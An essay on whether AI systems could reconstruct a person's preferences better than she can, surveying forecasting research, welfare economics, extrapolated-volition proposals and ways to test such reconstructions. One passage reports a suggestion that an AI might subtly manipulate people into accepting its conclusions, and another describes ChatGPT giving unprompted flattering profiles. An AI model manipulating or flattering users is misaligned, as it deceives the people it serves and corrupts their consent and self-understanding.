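People are often too optimistic about what they will do. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5, leaving out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then.

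The forecasts were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. An outsider who knew nothing about the individual students, only that such forecasts tend to be about three weeks short, could have removed the average error by adding three weeks to each one.

In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found a similar bias in people's forecasts of their own generosity. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked said they would buy at least one flower, but they expected only 56% of their fellow students to do so. In the end, 43% bought one. The students predicted other people's behavior much more accurately than their own, but knowing roughly how many students will buy a flower isn't enough to work out which students will. In experiments published in 2006, Epley and Dunning found that people's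 forecasts about themselves were more biased than their forecasts about others, but better at separating those who would do something from those who wouldn't.

An outsider can use this. Suppose ten people say whether they will go to the gym this week. Eight say yes and two say no. Four go, all of whom had said yes. Each yes counts as a forecast of 100% and each no as 0%. The score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

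| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Each person's own answer | 0.40 |
| 40% for everyone, the share who actually go | 0.24 |
| 50% for those who said yes, 0% for those who said no | 0.20 |

The best forecast combines what people say about themselves with what usually happens to people who say it. A system that did this would forecast these ten people's behavior better than they would themselves, but it would need their own answers.

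### Observers of one particular person

Buehler and colleagues also tested forecasts about specific people. They gave 123 students, the observers, information about another student who had to finish a computer assignment, including when that student expected to finish. Some observers also read the student's plans, some read how long similar work had taken the student, and some read both. While forecasting, 48% of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students who had to do the assignment.

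The observers were less optimistic but no more accurate. The students expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers' forecasts were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives some reason to doubt the common view that outsiders predict people's futures better, since these observers had the students' own forecasts and most also had records of past work. Observers have done better in other situations. In 2012, Erik Helzer and Dunning found that people predicted a peer's exam score more accurately than the peer did, because they gave more weight to past results and less to what the peer was hoping for.

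Another person's experience of something can predict how much someone will enjoy it better than a description can. In a small experiment that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The other woman's report roughly halved the error, although most of the women believed the profile would be more helpful. An AI system with millions of such reports could help people predict how much they would enjoy films or holidays. It would presumably help least where a person's tastes are unusual, which is also where she has most reason to want a model specific to her.

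Simine Vazire found in 2010 that whether people know themselves better than their friends do depends on the trait. She compared people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them with their behaviour in laboratory tests. People's own ratings were more accurate for anxiety, which is hard to see from outside, while their friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity, which are hard to judge honestly in oneself. If preferences work the same way, an outsider has the best chance of predicting better than Nadia on questions such as how generous she will be, and a poor chance on what she feels like eating.

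For years, the best-known evidence about computers was a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They used people's Facebook likes to predict their scores on a personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with those scores, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. Because the questionnaire scores came from each person's description of herself, this comparison couldn't show that the computer knew her better than she did. They also reported that the computer's scores predicted some facts about people's lives, such as drug use, better than people's own questionnaire scores did. That is closer to the evidence the forecasting claim needs, although a personality score isn't a person's own forecast of whether she will take drugs.

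### A crowd that believed people's plans

If observers correct for a person's optimism, a crowd with an incentive to be accurate should correct for it even more. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on Manifold, a website where users post questions and bet play money on the answers. A price of 60% means the crowd gives the outcome a 60% chance. The study collected 6,150 questions that 1,660 people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week, and compared them with questions about outside events, such as elections.

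The answer to the personal questions was yes 45.0% of the time, but their final prices averaged 49.4%. For outside events that other users had asked about, the gap was only 0.9 points. The average understates the error on questions that were still uncertain, because many prices end near 0 or 100% once the outcome is almost certain. Among personal questions with a final price of about 50%, the answer was yes only 39% of the time.

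This optimism didn't come from the opening price, which was nearly always the website's default of 50%. On the first day, bettors lowered prices on outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered prices on people's own goals by only 0.8 points. However, they lowered prices on whether someone would relapse or fall ill by 6.4 points, and the final prices on those questions were about right.

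Chen and colleagues suggest that bettors may have shared people's hopes or had little to go on except the goal itself. Bettors who had dealt with a person before did no better than strangers. The person's own bets accounted for 38% of the movement of prices towards the right answer, compared with 9% for bets by people who posted questions about outside events. Nearly half of the person's contribution came on the last day. Some of this knowledge is unimpressive, because by Saturday people know whether they have already been to the gym three times, and they can still go if they haven't.

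The results show that distance from a plan isn't enough to make observers realistic about it. They don't show that people forecast their own goals better than the crowd does, because the researchers had no record of the probability each person would have given at the start. On the first day, people's own bets pushed prices up on average. Correcting later prices for the optimism in earlier ones reduced their error by only 1.5%, because the crowd's main weakness was telling who would succeed from who would fail. A system with Nadia's calendar and gym records would have far better information than these bettors, but one with only her stated plans would be in much the same position as they were and might repeat her optimism.

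An outsider could predict a person's behavior very well without knowing what the person wanted. For example, the students who submitted their theses three weeks late presumably still wanted to submit them on time.

### Discarding choices made in error

To call a choice a mistake, an outsider has to judge it as well as predict it. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that tries to keep this judgement small. It starts with all of a person's choices and the circumstances in which she made them, such as the time of day or the way someone described the options. It then applies one rule:

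x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is available

If her choices between x and y conflict, the method leaves x and y unranked. It then discards choices where there is evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing, and applies the rule to the rest. As long as some choices between x and y remain, discarding others can rank the two options if they were unranked, but can't reverse an existing ranking.

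Suppose Nadia has £20,000 in savings. Account A charges 1% a year and account B charges £60. She chooses A when the bank gives its fee as 1%, and B when the bank gives A's fee as £200. If both choices count as evidence of her preferences, neither account ranks above the other. But when someone asks her what 1% of her savings is, she says £20. That error is a good reason to discard her choice of A, which leaves B ranked higher. She would almost certainly admit the mistake, and a system could spot it without knowing anything about her deeper values. Bernheim and Rangel's own example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that he wanted to be hit.

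The method is less helpful for Omar. Suppose he commits to reading whenever he decides in the morning, but scrolls whenever he decides in the evening. He isn't wrong about any fact either time, so the method leaves reading and scrolling unranked. Anyone who discards the evening choices as errors is no longer just correcting his beliefs, but deciding for him that his morning choices should count instead.

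Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics assumes, without defending it, that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, errors in the shell distort what the inner agent wants, and removing them will reveal a consistent set of preferences. The three objected that psychologists have found no such inner agent. A man might take cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with unlimited attention, perfect logic and complete self-control, he may still find whichever dessert he sees first more tempting, because none of these abilities determines which one he wants. If there is no mistake to remove, there is no reason to expect a single preference underneath his choices.

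Bernheim has since argued that his approach doesn't need an inner rational agent. It counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently if she understood them, and it accepts that her remaining choices may conflict. This seems a fair defense of the narrow method, which would leave cake and fruit unranked. But it doesn't support the claim that a system has removed all of Nadia's errors and found one complete utility function. That claim does require something like the inner agent, because otherwise removing the errors might not leave a complete ranking.

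Nadia's agreement is also an imperfect test of whether she made a mistake. The choice blindness experiments showed that people may agree too easily with what someone tells them about themselves. They can also be slow to accept that their record applies to them. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students acknowledged that they usually finished assignments only a day before the deadline, then made an optimistic forecast anyway. The optimism disappeared only when the researchers also had them work out how their past experience might apply to the current assignment. But a forecast copied straight from their record would have been much too pessimistic, so the students were partly right to think that this time would be different.

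### What a fully informed person would want

Nadia's idealised preferences might differ from anything she would say now, even after someone corrected her arithmetic. Philosophers who hold a full-information theory define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests a desire by exposing the person to the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and seeing whether the desire survives. If someone wants to be a surgeon only because he has a false picture of a surgeon's day, the desire should fade. In 1986, Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual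 Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The change matters because information can remove a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. A fully informed Nadia would know how every episode of her series ends, and might not want to watch it. She could still want the actual Nadia, who doesn't know, to enjoy finding out.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all the knowledge these theories require. The informed adviser might have to compare life in an Amish community with life in a city, knowing from the inside what each is like. But part of what it is like to live in the community may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers the city can't know that from the inside. If she lives the two lives one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets the first before starting the second, she will eventually have to recover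 both sets of memories at once, with unknown effects on her judgement. Sobel also worried that a being with that much knowledge might see an ordinary human life much as we would see living with severe brain damage, and base its advice on that view.

In a related objection, Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how a life seems to someone depends on her character as well as her information. A person who can fully appreciate a quiet life may lack the restlessness needed to appreciate an adventurous one. An adviser who could appreciate both might be so unlike Nadia that Nadia has no obvious reason to care what the adviser thinks.

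Defenders can stop requiring full information. Lonnie needed one fact, and most practical decisions need only a few. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013 replacing the single all-knowing adviser with many partly informed versions of the person, each with experience of a different life, who could vote or bargain. No single mind would then have to hold the experience of every life, but someone would have to choose the members and the voting rule. Dropping the requirement of full information is the more convincing reply, but it limits what the theory can claim. The theory then supports "she would want this if she knew she was dehydrated" much better than "this is what she would want all things considered".

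### Extrapolating a person's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want on reflection. The AI would first work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished they were. It would then combine these extrapolated wishes where they agree.

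In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Most people would say that Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that will grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include killing Steve.

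He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some other conclusions.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves, as when someone wants a banana only while he doesn't have one.

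All three should weaken the case for acting in a person's name much faster than they weaken a warning against it. If the result becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop and not guess. Distance also shows that there is a gradual scale from mistakes a person would admit to idealised preferences. Box B is at one end, and wishes that the present person couldn't even understand are at the other.

Yudkowsky admits that calling a procedure an extrapolation doesn't make it one. Someone could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the movements of its leaves as his wishes. Nobody would accept that procedure, but rejecting it doesn't determine which of the more sensible ones to use.

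### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed how little behaviour settles by itself, proposed in 2019 to start from what goes on in a person's head. His building blocks are partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. An AI would turn them into a utility function roughly as follows:

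1. Ask short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, and record each partial preference and its strength.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations that the person hasn't considered.
3. Adjust their weights according to her meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a wish to be more generous.
4. Add up the weighted preferences.

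Suppose Nadia's wish to relax has a weight of 5 and her wish to talk to her father has a weight of 4. She also wishes that tiredness had less influence over her. If this meta-preference cuts the weight of relaxing by 40%, to 3, talking to her father ranks first, but if the cut is only 10%, to 4.5, relaxing still does. She may have no view about the size of the cut, in which case what counts as her real preference depends on how the procedure is designed.

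Armstrong says that treating partial preferences as the raw material is a choice the facts don't require. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he denied that there is a true essence of human value to discover. He compared values to scientific concepts, which sometimes have one clear successor and sometimes several. For instance, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel.

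He hopes the details won't matter much, because a strong general preference, such as not wanting everyone to die, should keep any reasonable version of the procedure away from disaster. That may be enough for someone who wants a safe AI, but it is weaker support for a claim to know Nadia. Two versions could both avoid disaster and still give different answers about her evenings, her job and where she should live.

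### When reflection has more than one result

Nadia has a job offer abroad and is about to hear two arguments, one that her father is getting old and needs her nearby, and the other that people should be suspicious of guilt because it makes them give up things they would have loved. If she hears about guilt first, she may dismiss the point about her father as an example of it. If she thinks about her father first, the warning about guilt may sound like an excuse for leaving him. Depending on the order, careful reflection could lead her to opposite conclusions, and she could be content with either. Critics of extrapolation have argued that this could happen at every step, so that small accidents, such as her mood when she first hears an argument, would determine what she "would want".

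Yudkowsky's notion of spread offers a partial answer. Suppose an AI could simulate Nadia's reflection a thousand times, with the arguments in different orders. If she decided to call her father more often in 990 of them, the order would hardly matter to that conclusion. If she took the job in 520, reflection wouldn't settle the question, and an accurate map would leave the job and her present life unranked. This is like describing the would-be lawyer with a set of utility functions, except that there, one option ranked above another only if every function ranked it higher. Someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough, and which arguments and orders to include.

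Yudkowsky doesn't mind if an extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, as long as each is good. That is reasonable in a plan for humanity's future, but it doesn't help a system that claims to know what one person wants. Nadia might have a good life abroad or at home, and a system that picked one wouldn't have found out which she wanted.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a deeper difficulty in 2009 with a toy model of a mind in two parts. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act, but it can reward the conscious part with pleasure, punish it with pain, and change what it cares about. The conscious part makes all the decisions and does all the talking, and normally doesn't notice the unconscious part's influence. It may love number theory for its own sake because the unconscious part has settled on mathematics as a route to status. If politics begins to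 look like a better route, the conscious part will come to find mathematics pointless and want to help people instead.

If the whole mind's preferences count, this person wants status, and mathematics was only a means to it. If only the conscious part counts, the person wants mathematics or politics, depending on when someone asks. A compromise would need a rule for weighing the conscious and unconscious parts, and neither part supplies one. An observer could know every mechanism in this mind and still not know which answer to give.

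One reply is that the conscious part should count because only it can experience anything or endorse an aim. Yudkowsky similarly favours the person Fred wishes he were over the hatred Fred disowns. In Dai's model, though, the unconscious part could have created the wish to be a better person for its own purposes. Dai invented the model to test proposals like Yudkowsky's, and it isn't evidence that real minds are divided so neatly. But it does show that complete information about a mind needn't determine what the person wants.

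### What a person's refusal should count for

Suppose a system predicts that Nadia will skip the gym on Thursday, and she insists that she will go. Her confidence is evidence that she will, because she knows her own intentions, but if she skips it, the system was right despite her objection. We can therefore test whether a system forecasts her behavior better than she does by comparing both sets of predictions with how she acts.

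A claim that she has made a mistake is partly empirical. If she thinks 1% of £20,000 is £20, she is wrong whether or not she accepts the correct calculation. But if she understands the fee and still prefers account A, perhaps because a friend works at the bank, the system has not found a mistake that she would admit. Anyone who still calls her choice a mistake needs a standard of good choice that she doesn't share.

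Claims about idealised preferences rest on value judgements. Someone has to decide what counts as better reasoning, which parts of the mind to consult and how to treat conflicting results. After that, what the procedure would produce for Nadia is a factual question, though perhaps one that nobody can answer. She can accept every fact in the answer and still reject the procedure.

Her refusal can have several causes, and some deserve more weight than others. Armstrong expects people to say no almost automatically when a machine tells them what they truly prefer, because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in building the result. He also suggests, more worryingly, that an AI might subtly manipulate someone into accepting a result that its designers were confident was safe. If it did, that person's acceptance would no longer be evidence that the result was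 right.

Yudkowsky gives a stricter rule for people dealing with each other. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People are too unreliable at extrapolating each other's wishes, and too fond of running each other's lives, to overrule that disagreement. He doesn't extend the rule to a superhuman AI, partly because people can also say no out of ignorance. Someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified by some things that later generations were right to welcome.

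That is a good reason not to treat every refusal as final evidence about what a person would want on reflection. But the argument relies on hindsight, which an outside system would not have when making its claim about Nadia. The further its conclusion is from what she can understand and accept now, the less anyone can check it, and the more her considered refusal should count. If she has understood the case for taking the job abroad and decides to stay, her decision may not only be evidence of her preference but also settle one that was still open when the system made its prediction.

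## How a person can test a reconstruction

People recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Reading what a system has written about them and seeing whether it sounds right is therefore a poor test, though it is the one most people would try first.

### Recognising oneself in a description

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later he gave each student a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Thirty-four of the students gave the sketch a 4 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their personality. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the statements as true, and 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves.

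The students then credited the questionnaire, although it had played no part in producing the sketches. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5. Even the most sceptical student, who accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, gave the questionnaire a 4. Someone may likewise trust an AI system's other claims about her because its profile of her seemed accurate.

A statement can be true of Nadia without being informative about her. Forer compared such statements to saying that a person has two eyes. He concluded that a method deserves confidence only if it makes a variety of correct predictions that differ between people.

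The psychologist Paul Meehl later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online; 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested for the effect with AI. They had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their own investing, which were attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Flattering predictions attributed to AI scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity (an estimate for women with a bachelor's degree, the statistical model's reference group). The same kind of prediction scored 0.66 points lower when it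 was attributed to astrology, and unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking were not significantly more sceptical. The study included no genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have rated those higher.

A language model can produce this kind of flattery unprompted. The programmer Simon Willison describes a profile in which ChatGPT said he had a natural gift for making robust and resourceful tools, although its stored notes about him contained little more than the fact that he had built some open-source software.

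### Expecting an AI to choose as one would

People can also overestimate a system before they have seen any of its output. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia asked 300 Americans to make nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2026). The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of its average answer. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions, which contained nothing about any particular person.

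| Problem | What people chose | What they expected of the AI | What the AI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would be worth 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Each person's predictions also varied with their own choices. For every ten extra tokens a participant gave the stranger, they expected the AI to give about three and a half more, although it gave everyone the same answer. The pattern also appeared in a version of the giving game that participants had not yet played, so they weren't simply repeating remembered answers. Participants who used AI more often were no more accurate.

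It makes some sense for people to use their own choice as a clue to an AI's when they have little else to go on, and they did much the same when they predicted other people. But it can lead them to hand over decisions they would do better to make themselves. In He and colleagues' model, the loss from a choice grows with the square of its distance from what the person would have chosen. Suppose an AI chooses what suits the average person, and Nadia's ideal choice is 10 tokens away from that. Her real loss is 10², or 100. If she expects the AI to come 40% of the way towards her, she expects a distance of 6 and a loss of 36.

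A newer or personalised system might come closer to what people expect, but their expectation wouldn't be evidence that it had. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment did about as well as chance at picking the AI that predicted them better.

### Sealing the predictions

A better test uses predictions that someone records before Nadia chooses and that she can't see until afterwards. It could run as follows:

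1. Nadia writes down the target and the range of situations, such as which of two plans she will choose for a free evening over the next three months.
2. A friend collects the questions, or draws them at random from choices she is about to face.
3. The AI gives a probability for each option. The friend keeps the file, so that nobody can change it.
4. The friend also seals a set of baseline predictions, and Nadia seals forecasts of her own.
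5. Nadia chooses without looking at any of the predictions, and where possible she lives with what she chose.
6. She opens the files and scores every set on the same questions.
7. A few weeks later she answers some of the questions again.

The developer shouldn't pick the test questions, because easy ones make any system look good. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude's predictions from people's past choices were 99% accurate on the easy questions but only about 70% accurate on the others.

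For the same reason, the baseline has to be tested on the same questions. Always predicting the most common answer is a reasonable first baseline. A more demanding one is the same AI given the records of someone similar to Nadia, such as a colleague of her age who also lives alone. If the colleague's records predict Nadia's choices as well as her own do, the AI has learned only about people like her.

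Writing down a forecast that she will go to the gym may make Nadia more likely to go. Ellis and Huang didn't tell participants that their later choices would test the AI, because people might then have chosen whatever matched their earlier answers. Nadia can't hide the test from herself, but she could forecast only a random half of the questions, several weeks ahead, and check whether she chooses differently on that half than on the rest.

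### Scoring probabilities

Suppose one system gives a 51% chance that Nadia will choose dinner over the gym, and another gives 99%. If she chooses dinner, both predicted the right option, but they shouldn't get the same credit. The squared-error score from the earlier gym example takes into account how much probability each system gave to dinner, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% for dinner scores 0.3², or 0.09, if she chooses dinner, and 0.7², or 0.49, if she doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

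If Nadia would in fact choose dinner on 70% of such evenings, the average scores are:

| Forecast for dinner | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

The forecast of 70%, which is the true probability, gets the best score. A forecast of 90% scores no better than one of 50%, even though it favours the more likely option. Counting correct predictions would have hidden these differences, because the forecasts of 70%, 90% and 100% would all have counted as correct on 70% of the evenings.

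Probabilities also allow for questions on which Nadia has no settled preference. If she answers some questions differently when she repeats them, a good system should have given those questions probabilities closer to 50% than the rest. Brunet (2026) argues for a similar standard over long periods in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of people. By this standard, a good copy would match the range of responses a person might give and how likely each one is. Its response would sometimes differ from the person's, but it would still be one the person might have given.

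### How many choices a test needs

Luck has a large effect on short tests. Suppose a system really does predict 74% of Nadia's choices, and the baseline is known to predict 65%, the figures from Ellis and Huang's experiment. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of passing a system that is no better than the baseline, and to want an 80% chance of passing one that really scores 74%. The number of held-out choices required is then

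n = [(1.645 × √(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842 × √(0.74 × 0.26)) / (0.74 − 0.65)]² ≈ 165

where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. Nadia would pass the system if it got at least 118 of the 165 right. With only 13 choices, it would need to get 12 right to meet the same standard, and a system that really scores 74% would do that about one time in nine. Most good systems would fail.

Halving the gap between the system and the baseline roughly quadruples the number of choices needed, to about 680. The calculation also assumes that each choice is a separate piece of evidence. Sixty breakfasts don't meet that assumption if the person usually eats porridge, because a system that has noticed the habit will predict nearly all of them correctly. Scoring the system's probabilities should reduce the number somewhat, because it distinguishes wrong predictions made with low confidence from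 those made with high confidence.

Telling which of two systems is better for one person is even harder. When Claude made one set of predictions from a participant's choices and another from her written prompt, the two sets differed on a quarter of the questions, or about three out of 13. Only those three can show which set is better, because on the other ten both are right or both are wrong. If the sets are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of the three. The chance that the predictions from her choices win 3–0 is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, and the chance that either set wins 3–0 is one in four. So even a 3–0 result would be weak evidence of which system suits Nadia better.

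Ellis and Huang found that choices worked better for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, with ties for the rest. This split is very weak evidence that people differ in which method suits them. If choices had the same three-point advantage for everybody, and the two methods disagreed on a quarter of the questions, chance would still make choices look better for about 47% of people and prompts for about 31%. The link with departures from expected utility is better evidence that people differ. Even so, confirming a three-point advantage for one person would take about 1,700 questions.

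### Picking out one's own profile

Nadia can still use her sense of recognition if the test can show when it is wrong. The system writes profiles of her and of four people of similar age, work and background. A friend removes names, places and other identifying details, and Nadia tries to pick out her own profile. According to Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions*, the psychologist Barry Beyerstein suggested a test of whether the Barnum effect explains why a reading seems accurate. In his version, each client in a group reads all the anonymous profiles and picks one.

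With five profiles, Nadia has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one by luck. She could do three rounds with fresh profiles, perhaps about money, work and free time. If she were only guessing, she would have a 1 in 125 chance of getting all three right, but about a 1 in 10 chance of getting at least two right, so she should require all three.

If she passes, the profiles contain something distinctive that she recognises, though it might be a turn of phrase from her own messages. If she fails, the profiles may be generic, or accurate about something she doesn't see in herself. Beyerstein's test guards against self-deception but doesn't measure accuracy.

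Other people can judge too. Brunet proposes measuring how well a judge can tell a person's responses from a copy's:

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

A judge who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is right three quarters of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A judge who is right only a quarter of the time also has an advantage of 0.5, because being reliably wrong also requires telling the two apart. The result depends on the judge as well as the copy, since a copy that fools a stranger may not fool a spouse. To test preferences, the judges should see only choices. Otherwise a system could pass by copying Nadia's jokes or fail because its punctuation differs from hers.

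### Asking where reconstructions disagree

If Nadia has two rival reconstructions, she can compare them faster by answering only the questions on which they differ. Suppose they disagree on a quarter of all questions, and one is right on three quarters of those disagreements. She would need about 90 questions to find out which is better if she drew from the full set, but only about 23 if she kept to the disagreements. Their scores on these questions wouldn't show how accurate either one is overall, because both could be wrong about her where they agree.

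The method is most useful when rival accounts explain the same behaviour differently. Two accounts of Omar's present bias fitted his evenings, but one predicted that he would commit in the morning to scrolling 29% of the time, and the other predicted 65%. A dozen mornings would usually be enough to tell the two accounts apart.

### When the system contradicts the person

Suppose Nadia says she would rather keep her full salary than work four days a week for less, but a system concludes that she would prefer the four-day week. If "prefer" means the same thing in both cases, the two claims can't both be true. A high score for predicting how she spends her evenings wouldn't settle which one is true, so someone has to decide what would.

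She could test the reconstruction against what she later chooses. Suppose the system predicts in a sealed file that she will move to a four-day week next year. The file is sealed because reading the prediction might give her the idea. If she does make the move, the system forecast her behaviour better than she did. But she may still have been right about what she wanted at the time, since her father may have fallen ill later, or she may have grown tired of the commute.

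Another test is what Nadia chooses once she has better information. She may think that working a fifth less would cut her take-home pay by a fifth, when the cut would be smaller because her taxes would fall too. If the correct figures change her mind, the system has found a mistake that she admits. If they don't, the disagreement probably wasn't due to missing facts, or at least not to those facts. Whoever selects the information can steer the result, so Nadia should choose some of it herself, and a friend should check the rest.

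She could also try the four-day week for three months and record how satisfied she is. This is good evidence of how the arrangement suits her, far better than her forecast. But the trial might fall in summer, when any free Friday is pleasant, and she can't work full time during the same three months for comparison. And if she is saving to help her father, she might enjoy every free Friday and still prefer the money.

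Finally, she could think it over and say which she endorses. Her answer has the most authority where the preference depends on what she judges worth doing, and the least where she is suggestible. People will often defend a choice they never made, so she could also test how readily she agrees. The system could write twenty claims about her, and a friend could reverse ten of them at random. If she endorses the reversed claims nearly as often as the originals, her endorsement of the four-day week is also weak evidence that she prefers it.

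These tests can give different results, and the right one depends on what the system's developer is claiming. Her later choice can test the claim "she will move to four days", and her satisfaction can test "she would be happier". Only her considered judgement comes close to testing "this is what she really wants". She and the developer should agree on the test, and on what result would count against each of them, before either knows the outcome. Otherwise the developer can cite her satisfaction if she enjoys the trial and her "true preferences" if she doesn't.

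### Tossing a coin between the two

The trial's main weakness is that Nadia can't see how the alternative would have gone. Randomising gets around this, but only on average. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) invited undecided people to let a virtual coin on his website help them with decisions as serious as quitting a job or ending a relationship. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016) describes questions ranging from whether to divorce to whether to change hair colour.

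People who made an important change were substantially happier two and six months later than those who didn't. This alone doesn't show that changing helped, because those who changed may have had the most to gain. Levitt therefore compared people by how their coin had landed. For important decisions, those whose coin favoured a change were more likely to make one, more satisfied with their decision, and happier after six months.

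The coin swayed only some people, so the comparison needs an adjustment. Suppose that 60% of people make the change when the coin lands on change and 40% when it doesn't, and that the first group is 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only through what people do, the whole difference comes from the 20% whom it swayed. Changing must have made them 1 point happier on average (0.2 / 0.2).

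If people who are evenly torn judged their options correctly on average, the result of the coin toss should not affect their happiness. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes. The whole group would then be wrong in the same direction, and an outside system might correct that kind of error.

The study has several weaknesses. The participants had volunteered through a website and were willing to use a coin toss to help decide about their marriage, so they may not resemble other people. They reported their own happiness, and those who were pleased with a change may have been more willing to answer the later surveys. Someone who left a job because of a coin toss may also have needed to believe that leaving was a good idea. Above all, the participants were undecided, so the results don't show that a person with a firm preference would be better off overruling it.

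Nadia could adapt the design to compare her own judgement with a system's advice. Whenever the two disagree about something minor, such as a film or a weekend trip, she tosses a coin to decide which to follow, and a week later she rates how happy she is with the result. She then groups the ratings by how the coin landed and compares them, including the times she ignored the coin, because leaving those out would drop the advice she liked least.

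Suppose her ratings typically vary by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the advice is really 1 point better. By the same standard as before, she would need about 100 disagreements to detect the difference. If she followed the coin so loosely that it changed what she did only half the time, she would need about 400. She would also know whether she or the AI had picked each film, and might rate her own picks more generously.

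For important decisions, a developer would have to combine many people's results. If a thousand people who were undecided about a job each tossed a coin to decide whether to follow their own inclination or a system's advice, the developer could learn whether the advice was better on average. If it was, Nadia would know that the advice tends to help people in her position, but it might still be wrong for her.

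### Choices that no test reaches

Some choices are too rare to score. Nadia may make three or four career decisions in her life, far fewer than 165. She could answer 165 hypothetical questions about careers instead, but the test would then measure how well the AI predicts her answers rather than her decisions, and people often answer differently when nothing is at stake.

A person sees only one outcome of an irreversible choice. If she sells her childhood home and regrets it, she won't find out whether she would have regretted keeping it. She may also have good reason not to decide something like this by tossing a coin. She is therefore likely never to test the disagreements with the reconstruction that matter most to her.

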